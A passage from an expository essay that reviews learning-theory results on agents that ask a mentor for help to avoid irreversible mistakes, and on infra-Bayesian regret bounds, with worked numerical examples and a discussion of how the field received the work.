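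For example, suppose a robot has to open one of two valves, and the wrong one will destroy the plant. Under hypothesis 1, valve A is safe and B is fatal. Under hypothesis 2, the reverse is true. The robot samples hypothesis 2 and is about to open B, but it delegates to the mentor because the mentor would never open B under hypothesis 1. The mentor opens A, which rules out hypothesis 2, since the mentor would never open A under it. After one request, the robot knows that A is safe, which it could not have learned safely on its own.

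If the agent kept every hypothesis, it might delegate for a very long time because of very improbable ones. It therefore discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. With N hypotheses, the chance that it discards the true one is at most η(N − 1), or 9% when N = 10 and η = 0.01.

The threshold also limits how often the agent needs help. When the agent delegates because of a disagreement, at least two hypotheses each have probability of at least η but make different predictions about the mentor. One implies that the mentor takes the proposed action more than ε of the time, and the other implies that the mentor never does. Watching the mentor therefore provides at least order ηε of information in expectation. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of requests is at most about ln N/(ηε). With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about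 2,300, ignoring a constant factor.

Kosoy measures time through the discount factor γ. An agent with discount factor γ cares about roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100. With regret scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and η and the time between draws chosen to suit γ, the bound is

regret ≤ C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4)

where |A| is the number of actions, t measures how much a recoverable mistake can cost, and C is an unspecified constant. The bound holds once γ is close enough to 1, and Kosoy gives an explicit formula for how close.

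The bound goes to zero slowly as γ approaches 1. Making the horizon 10,000 times longer divides the bound by only ten, though it also multiplies the number of requests by only ten. The dependence on N, the number of hypotheses, is worse, because each doubling of N multiplies the horizon needed for a given bound by at least 64. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1, t = 1 and C = 1, the bound is below 1, and so informative, only if the horizon exceeds 55 million steps. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 550 billion steps.

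Running the agent is easy when N is small. It updates N probabilities at each step, and standard methods find the best policy for each hypothesis in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. But N grows exponentially with the number of separate facts the agent doesn't know, so thirty unknown yes-or-no facts give about a billion hypotheses. A large computer could still update a billion probabilities, but the regret bound would be uninformative for any horizon shorter than about 10^57 steps, so it stops being useful long before the computation becomes impossible.

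Kosoy acknowledges other limits in the paper. It assumes finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and the designer has to fix the discount factor in advance. The condition on the mentor may be the most important limit. In the 2017 post Kosoy called a version of it "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", because it presupposes a mentor who can already avoid every catastrophe. MIRI's *New paper* (2019), which announced that Kosoy would present the work at a workshop of a large machine learning conference, mentions a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the mentor could not handle alone, and versions that protect the agent's reward signal and the mentor's advice from tampering. Kosoy's paper includes none of these results.

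### Surviving every step

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) first set rewards aside and considered only survival. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, given no catastrophe so far. The agent's chance of surviving all T steps is therefore the product of its payoffs, and the aim is to bring that chance close to the mentor's.

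An agent whose payoff is 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps loses only 0.001 per step compared with a perfect mentor, which is excellent by the usual standard of average regret. But its chance of surviving all 1,000 steps is only 37%. So the total regret has to shrink toward zero as the number of steps, T, grows, whereas an ordinary no-regret learner needs only the average to shrink. This is possible because the designer chooses the agent's settings to suit T, so that an agent with a longer run asks more questions and takes smaller risks. The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality one sees whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

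The agent can learn from the mentor's answers only if it can apply them to new situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume local generalization. They represent each situation as a point in an n-dimensional space. If the agent takes the mentor's action from one situation and uses it in another, the risk is higher than that of the mentor's own choice there by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on a medical scan probably carry similar risks of cancer, so advice about one should be nearly right for the other.

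Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with local generalization and a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, the agent's chance of causing one approaches 1 in the worst case if the number of questions grows more slowly than T. Their construction divides the line from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and which one is independent of the other sections. The other action carries a risk of at most L/(2f), which is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges.

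Suppose the agent faces 100 million random situations on this line and asks 10,000 questions, with L = 1 and f set to a million. It never asks about at least 99% of the sections, and in those it can only guess. It is wrong about half the time, and each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of L/(4f), or one in four million. Fifty million wrong guesses at that risk add up to about 12.5 expected catastrophes, so the chance of having none is around four in a million. More computing power wouldn't help, because the agent lacks the information.

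The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily irregular. For the positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that this policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting, where only the number of wrong predictions matters. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right. Another is that the class has a finite VC dimension and situations are not too concentrated, meaning that no group of them is more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed baseline distribution.

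A mentor who brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance shows the difference. The class of such rules has a VC dimension of 1. If distances vary randomly, a learner soon narrows the threshold to a small range. But an adversary can keep choosing a distance in the middle of the remaining range and force a mistake every time, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

Under either condition, an agent can survive nearly as well as its mentor while asking questions less and less often. In one dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms, the total regret shrinks as T^(−1/3) and the number of questions grows as T^(5/6). The agent chooses among policies by exponential weighting. It asks questions at random times to update the weights and whenever a situation is unfamiliar. In the authors' summary, a policy class that is learnable without the risk of catastrophe is also learnable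 with that risk if the agent can ask for help.

### Three reductions

The paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a Markov decision process where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets it. The same three authors and Juan Liévano-Karim solved this problem in "Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help", which contains the "Heaven or Hell" example. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then follows its own trajectory, so an agent in Hell gets no credit for acting as well as it can there. They allow the state space to be infinite, on the grounds that an agent in the real world will never see exactly the same state twice.

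The proof uses three reductions in sequence, each turning an algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder problem. For example, suppose states lie on a line, L = 1, T is 100 million, and the mentor's policy comes from a class with a Littlestone dimension of 20. A learner that sees the mentor's action at every step can predict it with at most 20 mistakes.

The first reduction cuts how often the learner sees the mentor's action. The agent asks at random with probability k/T, where k is the number of questions it is allowed, and runs the original learner only on the steps where it asks. With k at a million, it asks 1% of the time. It may repeat a mistake about 100 times before it asks and finds out, so the bound on the expected number of mistakes rises from 20 to 2,000. The idea goes back to 2005 work by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues.

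The second reduction limits the risk from each mistake. The agent works out which action the learner would take in the current state. It then looks for the nearest earlier state where it asked for help due to unfamiliarity and the mentor took that same action. If the nearest one is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks again and copies the mentor. Otherwise it follows the learner. By local generalization, a mistake in a familiar state then adds at most Lε to the risk. With ε = 0.0001, the 2,000 mistakes add at most 0.2 in total.

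This caution requires extra questions, because the states in which the agent asks have to cover the space. On a line of length 1, that takes on the order of 1/ε, or 10,000, questions for each action, which is small compared with the million random questions.

The third reduction gets from survival to reward without changing the algorithm. It works because the agent never sees any payoffs, so its behavior can't depend on them. The bound of 0.2 therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including one chosen afterward. For any group of states, such as those in which a robot still works, and any later step, an action's payoff can be defined as the chance that the robot will be in that group at that step if the mentor takes over right after the action. The agent's losses in this payoff, added up over time, equal the difference between the mentor's chance of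 being in the group at that step and the agent's.

So at every step, the mentor's probability of being in any given group of states exceeds the agent's by at most 0.2. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most 0.2 in expected reward per step by being in worse states, or 20 million over the whole run. It loses at most 2,000 more by taking worse actions than the mentor would in the states it reaches. Plaut and colleagues call these losses state-based and action-based regret, and believe this split is new. This version of the proof needs local generalization only for what happens next, and the rewards can be arbitrary.

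A regret of 20 million out of a possible 100 million, or 20%, isn't impressive, but the percentage falls as the run gets longer. With a trillion steps and the settings adjusted to match, the same calculation gives 2%, and the agent asks at random only 0.1% of the time.

### The rate and the running time

In general, both regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to constant and logarithmic factors, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Dividing by T gives the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks.

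| Dimensions | Exponent | Average after a million steps | Steps until the average is 10% | Steps until the average is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10,000 | 100 million |
| n = 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10^22 | 10^44 |

At a billion steps per second, 10^22 steps would take about 300,000 years. With 100 dimensions, still few for a camera image, reaching 10% would take 10^202 steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The bound does strictly apply at finite times, but with ten dimensions we can learn little more about a real agent from it than from a result about the limit.

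The size of the space is the cause, not the irreversible mistakes. If states range from 0 to 1 in each dimension and the agent needs an answer within about 0.1 of every state, it needs on the order of ten answers in one dimension and ten billion in ten dimensions. Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite state spaces, under a similar smoothness assumption but with every error recoverable. So permanent mistakes don't worsen this exponent when a mentor is available. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could improve it, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

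The running time is no better. When the policy class has a finite VC dimension d, the agent replaces it with a finite list of policies that approximates every member to within 1/T. It keeps a weight for each policy on the list and sums the weights at every step. The standard construction lists up to (41T)^d policies. For a million steps, that is more than 10^15 policies when d = 2 and about 10^76 when d = 10. The bound is polynomial in T for a fixed d but exponential in d, so the algorithm isn't efficient in general.

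Both papers point to a possible remedy. Other theorists have shown that, when situations are not too concentrated, an agent can learn without writing out such a list by making a small number of calls to an optimization routine. Nobody has yet applied this to the problem with a mentor, though Plaut, Zhu and Russell were optimistic that it would work. The agent also needs to measure the distance from its current state to earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and they describe building one as a major open problem.

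### What changed along the way

Plaut and colleagues know of only two earlier papers that use outside help to bound regret on reward when some mistakes are permanent, one by Kosoy and one by Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and colleagues, both from 2019. Their main objection is that both papers assume a finite number of states, so the agent can eventually ask about every one. They also write that Kosoy's method requires computing a Bayesian posterior, "which is intractable without strong assumptions", and that Kosoy's strong assumption is a finite number of hypotheses. They group Cohen and Hutter's guarantee with those that measure an agent's performance only from whatever state it has ended up in.

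Their criticism that both earlier bounds grow linearly with the number of states seems mistaken. The number of states does not appear in Kosoy's main bound, which depends on the number of hypotheses. Kosoy left bounds in terms of states and actions to future work.

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States | Finitely many | Possibly infinitely many, with a distance between them |
| Starting knowledge | N hypotheses about environment and mentor, one of them true | A class of policies that contains the mentor's |
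| Mentor | Never enters a trap, sometimes takes the best action | Need not be safe or optimal, but its actions must carry over to similar states |
| Reference policy | The best policy | The mentor |
| Average regret | (1 − γ)^(1/4) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) |
| Weights to update at each step | N | Up to about (41T)^d |

Both papers address the same core problem, in which the agent has one life, some mistakes are permanent, and it must come to rely on itself while doing well by a standard that counts every past mistake. Both also assume a form of realizability. For Plaut's agent, the mentor's policy must be in its policy class, which is a weaker assumption than having a true model of the world.

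Plaut's later agent copies its mentor, so it can't do better than the mentor and will be careless if the mentor is. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward with help from a mentor who is merely safe and occasionally right. However, Plaut drops the requirement that the mentor avoid every trap, which Kosoy considered unrealistic, and adds the assumptions that the agent can recognize similar states and that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn.

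Dropping the posterior did not make the computation tractable, because the exponential weights in Plaut's agent are in effect a posterior over what the mentor might do, and they cover an enormous list of policies. The improvement is that regret grows much more slowly with the length of the list, N. Kosoy's bound grows as N^1.5, while Plaut's grows with d log T, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of policies. For 10^76 policies, that factor is about 140. In one dimension the two rates are otherwise alike, since T^(−1/4) corresponds to (1 − γ)^(1/4) for a horizon of T steps. Prediction with expert advice also combines modest regret with intractable computation.

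### Where the later authors got the problem

Plaut and colleagues knew the alignment literature. They cite Kosoy as well as Cohen and Hutter, whose word "mentor" they share, and they thank Michael Cohen for comments in both papers. They work at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, with funding from Open Philanthropy. Plaut, Zhu and Russell wrote that they had deliberately avoided Bayesian methods because of concerns about tractability, though they thought it was too early to abandon these methods. This is direct evidence for part of the usual explanation, since people who wanted to reach learning theorists saw the posterior as an obstacle.

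But Plaut and colleagues don't present their work as an attempt to make Kosoy's theorem efficient, and their proofs use tools from standard online learning rather than building on hers. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, starts from a more practical worry, that AI systems misbehave in situations unlike those they trained on. It proposes that a system should detect such situations and act cautiously, for instance by asking for help. Plaut and colleagues probably took encouragement and some vocabulary from the earlier alignment papers, and arrived at their own version of the problem through this practical worry.

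The idea of asking for help predates all of this work. Kosoy credits it to a 1997 reinforcement learning paper by Jeffery Clouse. Kosoy was also not the only alignment researcher to try the methods of standard learning theory. An earlier Alignment Forum post, *Online Learning 3: Adversarial Bandit Learning with Catastrophes*, had already obtained sublinear regret with a sublinear number of exploration steps, for a learner whose beliefs about the risks contain some truth.

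Maillard's paper, on irreversible dynamics, came out in July 2019, the same month as the public version of Kosoy's. Ronald Ortner, who co-wrote it, had helped prove one of the standard regret bounds for reinforcement learning, which assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. So at least a few established theorists found permanent mistakes worth studying, and they worked with explicit bounds from the start. This weakens the idea that the subject itself lies outside the field's interests, but only two papers gave such bounds before Plaut's, which is very little for a problem this basic.

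The reception of the later work is encouraging but hard to interpret. Kosoy's paper had gone to a workshop, while the first of Plaut's two papers appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, and Plaut and colleagues published the second in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. But the journal's editor for the second paper was Laurent Orseau, who had proved the negative result about AIXI's asymptotic optimality, so its acceptance didn't depend on persuading an editor new to alignment theory. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026), a follow-up paper, replaces the mentor with an option to abstain because a mentor may not always be available. It is too early to tell whether theorists with no connection to alignment will take up the problem.

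## Infra-Bayesian regret bounds at COLT and in JMLR

Kosoy's theorem about mentors is part of a larger program, the learning-theoretic agenda, which produced two papers in leading learning theory venues in 2025, one in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) and one at COLT. Both prove explicit finite-time regret bounds but offer no efficient algorithm. Their reception therefore helps distinguish the effect of intractability from that of purely asymptotic results, the two supposed faults of alignment theory.

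### Worlds that the agent cannot model

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy lists nonrealizability, where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses, as one of the problems with AIXI-like agents. The real world is more complicated than any hypothesis an agent with limited computing power can use, so a bound that covers only environments among the agent's hypotheses doesn't guarantee anything about its performance in the real world.

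*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a critical explainer, illustrates how badly an agent can do in this situation. Suppose an agent sees a 0 or a 1 at each step and has two actions, one of which always earns one unit less reward than the other. Under all its hypotheses, the observations are independent random draws. One possible policy takes the worse action for as long as the observations alternate (0, 1, 0, 1 and so on), then takes the better action forever. If any of the hypotheses is true, the chance that the pattern lasts 20 steps is at most about one in a million, and the policy's total expected loss is only about two units. The policy is therefore nearly perfect by the usual standard, but it loses a unit at every step forever in a world where the observations always alternate.

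A Bayes-optimal agent can also fail. In another of the explainer's examples, the observations spell out in Morse code promises of a large reward if the agent continues taking the costly action a while longer. The promises are always false, but an agent with an unfortunate prior keeps believing them for a sizable part of its life.

### Judging an action by its worst case

Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to deal with such problems. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described it as a framework for handling nonrealizability in reinforcement learning. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes some regularities of the world and leaves the rest open. For each action it specifies a credal set, a convex set of probability distributions over what might happen, without assigning probabilities to the distributions themselves. The distribution that applies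 may change at every step and depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent values each action at its lowest expected reward over the set, as if an adversary picked the distribution, and chooses the action with the highest value.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that pay either 1 or nothing. Learning theorists call this kind of problem a bandit and the choices arms. Arm A pays half the time. All the agent knows about arm B is that its chance of paying lies between 0.4 and 0.9 and may change every round. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over this interval, and with a uniform prior it expects 0.65 from B and chooses it. An infra-Bayesian agent values B at its worst case, 0.4, and chooses A, which guarantees an average of 0.5. If B would have paid 90% of the time, the infra-Bayesian agent misses out on an average of 0.4 per round. This loss doesn't count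 as regret, because regret is measured against the best average reward the agent could have guaranteed, which is 0.5.

The agent has something to learn once it has more than one hypothesis. Suppose it also considers the hypothesis that B's chance of paying never drops below 0.6. If that is true, B guarantees 0.6, so an agent with low regret has to earn about 0.6 per round. It can play B until the average payoff is clearly below 0.6 and then switch to A for good. If B pays only 40% of the time, the agent will usually notice within 100 rounds, losing about 10 units compared with A. B could also pay 60% of the time for thousands of rounds before dropping to 40%, but the agent would already have gained more than it then loses. If B always pays 70% of the time, both hypotheses are true, and the agent earns at least what the more favorable one guarantees.

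Credal sets don't automatically solve the problem with alternating observations. Suppose the agent loses two units each time it sees a 1 and one unit each time it takes the penalized action. An adversary with full control of the observations can make any policy lose two units per step by showing only 1s. Alternating the observations also makes the bad policy lose two units per step on average, because it responds with the penalized action. The bad policy therefore does no worse than a good one in the worst case, and it still has low regret.

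Richer hypotheses help, as the explainer illustrates with a sequence that has a 1 at every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere. A simple agent may be unable to represent this rule, but it could have the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth observation is a 0 and the rest can be anything. Under this hypothesis an adversary can show 1s at most 67% of the time, and the square-free sequence has them 61% of the time. If the agent reacted to that sequence with the high-loss action, an adversary would give up the other 6 percentage points to trigger it. Low regret under the hypothesis therefore rules out that reaction, even though the agent has no exact model of the sequence. Nobody knows how many such hypotheses an agent would need in the real world, and the explainer describes the general guarantees as "pretty weak"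 so far. Its theorems about learning are also asymptotic, establishing that regret vanishes as the agent looks further ahead but not how fast.

### Rates for imprecise bandits

The theory first appeared as a series of online posts with its own vocabulary. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* now has a note advising newcomers to start elsewhere, partly because the notation is obsolete. Kosoy restated a simple case in standard terms in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Her adviser was Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who co-wrote a standard textbook on learning theory. A shorter version appeared in JMLR under the same title (Kosoy, 2025), edited by Kevin Jamieson, a specialist in bandits. The title and abstract do not use the word "infra-Bayesian". Kosoy presents the work as a generalization of linear bandits, a standard model,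 using the existing theory of imprecise probability, and thanks Shalev-Shwartz for stressing the need for examples.

One example concerns traffic lights. Residents of a neighborhood drive to either the beach or the cinema, and both routes cross a third road. The expected total number of leisure trips is fixed but unknown, while the split varies with the weather, the films and other things that nobody can model. Each hypothesis therefore specifies the expected total and leaves the split open.

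Suppose each light has a 60-second cycle. If both lights are red for 20 seconds per cycle, a resident waits 3.3 seconds on average on either route. If the beach light is red for 10 seconds and the cinema light for 30, the average waits are 0.8 and 7.5 seconds. The equal setting is better because its average wait is shorter in the worst case, when everyone goes to the cinema. The standard bandit models don't fit this problem. Stochastic bandits require each arm to have a fixed distribution of outcomes. Adversarial bandits allow any rewards, but useful bounds for them require either a limited number of arms or rewards that depend on the arm in some regular way.

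If hypothesis H gives arm x the credal set H(x), Kosoy defines regret over N rounds as

N · max_x min_{ζ ∈ H(x)} E_ζ[r] − (the lowest expected total reward that an adversary obeying H can force on the agent)

where E_ζ[r] is the expected reward under distribution ζ. She acknowledges that this is a weaker standard than the usual one for adversarial bandits, which compares the agent with the best single arm in hindsight.

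The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that are consistent with the data. It picks the one that promises the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the set substantially. If the outcomes fit the hypothesis, the agent is earning roughly what it was promised. If they don't, the agent discards the hypothesis and tries another. Up to constants and logarithms, the main term of the regret bound is

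(R/S) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N

D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and D_W is the number of linear conditions each hypothesis imposes on the expected outcome. R and S describe the geometry of the problem. S is small when a credal set only grazes the edge of the range of possible outcomes, and R resembles a condition number, which measures how much a calculation can magnify small errors. Kosoy's thesis gives examples in which a bound of this type must depend on R and S. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound and can be infinite.

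In another example, a doctor adjusts a patient's medication every month to control three symptoms, one of which is unpredictable. Kosoy calculates that S is 1, R is at most 12, D_Z is 10 and D_W is 5. If the best and worst possible rewards differ by 1, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound drops below the largest possible regret after 21 million months, or about 1.75 million years. Although this is a finite-time bound, it guarantees no more within a patient's lifetime than an asymptotic result would.

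The theorem also leaves out some simple cases. Each hypothesis must define its credal sets by equations, which excludes the interval for arm B if the agent sees only the payoffs. Kosoy found that hypotheses that only put an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. She also writes that "our analysis ignored computational complexity" and lists it as a question for future work.

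### The decision-estimation coefficient

The COLT paper, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), covers a much larger range of problems. It extends the decision-estimation coefficient, a mainstream tool that Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021. Foster, Golowich and Han refined it in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023). They compare its role in decision-making to that of the VC dimension in learning from examples.

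A model M gives a distribution over rewards and observations for every decision a, and f^M(a) is the expected reward. The learner has a current estimate M̄ of the true model and picks its decision at random from a distribution p. For a tolerance ε, the coefficient is

dec_ε(M̄) = min_p max_M { max_a f^M(a) − E_{a∼p}[f^M(a)] }

where the maximum covers only models that satisfy E_{a∼p}[D²(M̄(a), M(a))] ≤ ε². D is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same result. The models that meet this condition are the ones that the learner's data could barely distinguish from its estimate. A good p therefore earns nearly the best reward in all of those models, and it reveals the error if any other model is true.

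Suppose a learner estimates that each of ten slot machines pays half the time. In the alternative models, one machine pays with probability 1/2 + Δ. The squared distance is about Δ²/2 for that machine and 0 for the rest, so it averages Δ²/20 if the learner picks machines evenly. With ε = 0.01, the learner could miss any Δ up to about 0.045. At that Δ, it loses about 0.04 per round because it picks the better machine only a tenth of the time. The right tolerance for T rounds is about 1/√T, so an ε of 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 rounds and a total regret of about 400. The standard rate for this problem is the square root of the number of machines times T, which gives √(10 × 10,000) ≈ 316.

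Foster and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, worst-case regret is at least T times the coefficient at ε ≈ 1/√T. They also gave an algorithm whose regret is at most T times the coefficient at ε ≈ √(ln |M| / T), where |M| is the number of models.

Both results are information-theoretic. Foster and colleagues describe the coefficient as a measure of statistical complexity, meaning how much data the learner needs. A learner using the definition has to search over all distributions p and all models, and neither bound accounts for how long that takes. The bounds depend on the number of models only through its logarithm, as in prediction with expert advice. This line of work is central to the mainstream theory of decision-making.

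### From single distributions to credal sets

Appel and Kosoy changed the definition in three ways to allow credal sets. One change was to replace the distance with an asymmetric one, the largest distance from any distribution in the estimate to the nearest distribution in the model. If the estimate is that a machine pays exactly 60% of the time, and the model is that it pays between 40% and 90% of the time, the distance from the estimate to the model is zero because 60% is within that range. The distance from the model to the estimate is positive.

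They also replaced the learner's expected reward under the model with its expected reward under the estimate, because the model gives only a worst case. Finally, they softened the cutoff, so that a model at twice the permitted squared distance counts with half its weight. With the original sharp cutoff, they could prove nothing about models just beyond it.

The learner also needs a way to form estimates, so Appel and Kosoy designed a kind of prediction market. Each model acts as a bettor with some wealth and bets against the market's forecast when the two disagree. The algorithm chooses its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. The forecasts therefore can't keep contradicting a true model, because its bettor would end up with more than the total wealth. The market also needs a bettor that always bets that rewards will be lower than forecast, because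 a forecast can be too optimistic without contradicting a true model. For example, if a true model implies only that a machine pays at least 70% of the time, and the machine actually pays 80% of the time, a forecast of 90% is consistent with the model but too high.

With |H| models, the total squared error of these forecasts relative to a true model is at most ln(2|H|/δ) with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 models and 99% confidence, the bound is about 12. Appel and Kosoy cite logical induction as one of the inspirations for the market, so an idea from one of MIRI's most asymptotic papers contributed to an explicit finite bound.

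Their main theorem bounds regret by

2T · dec_ε + α + 2Tδ

where α limits the forecasts' total excess optimism and grows roughly as √T. The tolerance ε is the square root of the forecasts' total squared error divided by T. They also proved a lower bound, which is considerably looser than that of Foster and colleagues. The table shows how both bounds grow with T, leaving out the cost of estimation.

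| Coefficient shrinks in proportion to | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | None |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

These bounds still determine which problems are learnable at a power-law rate, meaning that regret grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1. No algorithm can achieve such a rate if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The proposed algorithm achieves one if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T.

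Appel and Kosoy applied the theorem to two problems. For the bandits in Kosoy's JMLR paper, they reduced the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from D_Z² to D_Z, which matches the standard theory of linear bandits. For the patient with three symptoms, the same rough calculation gives 6,000 years instead of 1.75 million. The second problem was reinforcement learning in episodes of H steps, with S states, A actions and a credal set for what follows each action. They obtained regret of order H√(S³AT) over T episodes. In the abstract in the COLT proceedings, they say that both results improve on the best earlier ones, "except that we do not address computational efficiency".

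COLT's reviewers accepted the paper with this admission in its abstract. Rejecting it on those grounds would have been odd, since the work it extends has the same limitation. Learning theorists welcome computationally efficient algorithms but don't require them in a result about how much data a problem needs.

### Games against a hidden opponent

The earlier result on reinforcement learning came from researchers outside the alignment field. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied how well a player can do over K episodes of a game if it sees the states and its own rewards but never the opponent's moves. Kosoy points out that one can read their result as a theorem about credal sets, where the opponent's hidden move is the adversary's choice of distribution.

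Tian and colleagues first showed that matching the best policy in hindsight can take exponentially many episodes. In their example, the player makes H two-way choices per episode and earns a reward only if all of them are right, while the opponent scrambles the states so that they reveal nothing. As in the password game, the player can only guess, which takes on the order of 2^H episodes, or about a billion when H is 30. They therefore compared the player with the minimax value, the reward it could guarantee against the strongest opponent. By this measure they achieved regret of order K^(2/3), and they list efficiency among their algorithm's main advantages. So five years before Appel and Kosoy's paper, mainstream theorists had already adopted a worst-case standard for their own reasons, and had both a regret rate and an efficient algorithm for it.

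Appel and Kosoy improved K^(2/3) to √K, but with a less efficient algorithm. With ten states and two actions, and after adjusting for the different reward scales, their bound becomes smaller after about 20 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The comparison isn't quite fair, as Liu, Luo and colleagues explained in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026), because Appel and Kosoy's adversary can respond to the player's current action, whereas in Tian's setting both sides move at once. For example, if the player wins a round by matching the opponent's choice of heads or tails and both choose simultaneously, the player can guarantee an average of 1/2 by choosing at random. If the opponent sees the player's choice first, the player can guarantee nothing. A player who loses every round therefore has zero regret by Appel and Kosoy's measure but regret of 1/2 per round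 by Tian's.

In November 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues achieved √K regret, by a measure at least as strict as Tian's, in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*. Their algorithm keeps a weight for every table in a collection of guesses about future losses. With ten states, five steps per episode and 10,000 episodes, the collection can contain about 10^47 tables. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve the same rate, much as Appel and Kosoy did.

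This exchange is useful evidence because Liu and colleagues work on mainstream learning theory. They noticed the COLT paper within a year and criticized its measure of regret, not its running time. They then gave up efficiency to get a better rate. However, they cite Appel and Kosoy mainly to explain why the earlier bound doesn't settle their question, and their algorithms build on other work. The exchange shows that some learning theorists have responded to the paper, but not that they have adopted credal sets.

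*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) takes up the question of efficiency that Kosoy left open. It relates her work to a similar framework by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, in which each hypothesis assigns each example a set of acceptable labels and the learner has to guess any one of them.

### An implementation for stateless problems

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues described the first working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent handles only small problems without states, such as bandits. A credal set contains infinitely many distributions, but the worst case always occurs at one of its corners, so the program stores only the corners. When the set has only one corner, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent, which the team confirmed on four ordinary bandits.

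In one experiment, arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses arm 2, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of reward. The team compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of a particular pair of probabilities. Some of these agents chose arm 1 and risked a chance of only 0.3. The comparison is weak because, as the team acknowledges, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

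A second experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in an opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second box, containing $1, untouched. Taking only the opaque box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly both above and below that threshold. But the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

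The most informative experiment has two arms, one that gives a reward 70% of the time and one that gives a reward 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the 70% arm also has some chance of losing the agent 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is the 70% arm and the worst case for whether the world is risky.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
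|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Worst-case reasoning protected the agent from a badly wrong prior, but gave it no advantage over a Bayesian agent with the right one. In mostly safe worlds its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. Choosing the worse arm 99 times would produce that much regret, so the agent evidently almost never tried the better one. Aryal and colleagues note that regret still grows in proportion to time. Their agent also doesn't implement the algorithms from the JMLR or COLT papers, so the bounds in those papers don't apply to it. The work came out of SPAR, a mentoring program for AI safety research, and appeared at a workshop of a reinforcement learning conference.

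### What still lacks bounds or algorithms

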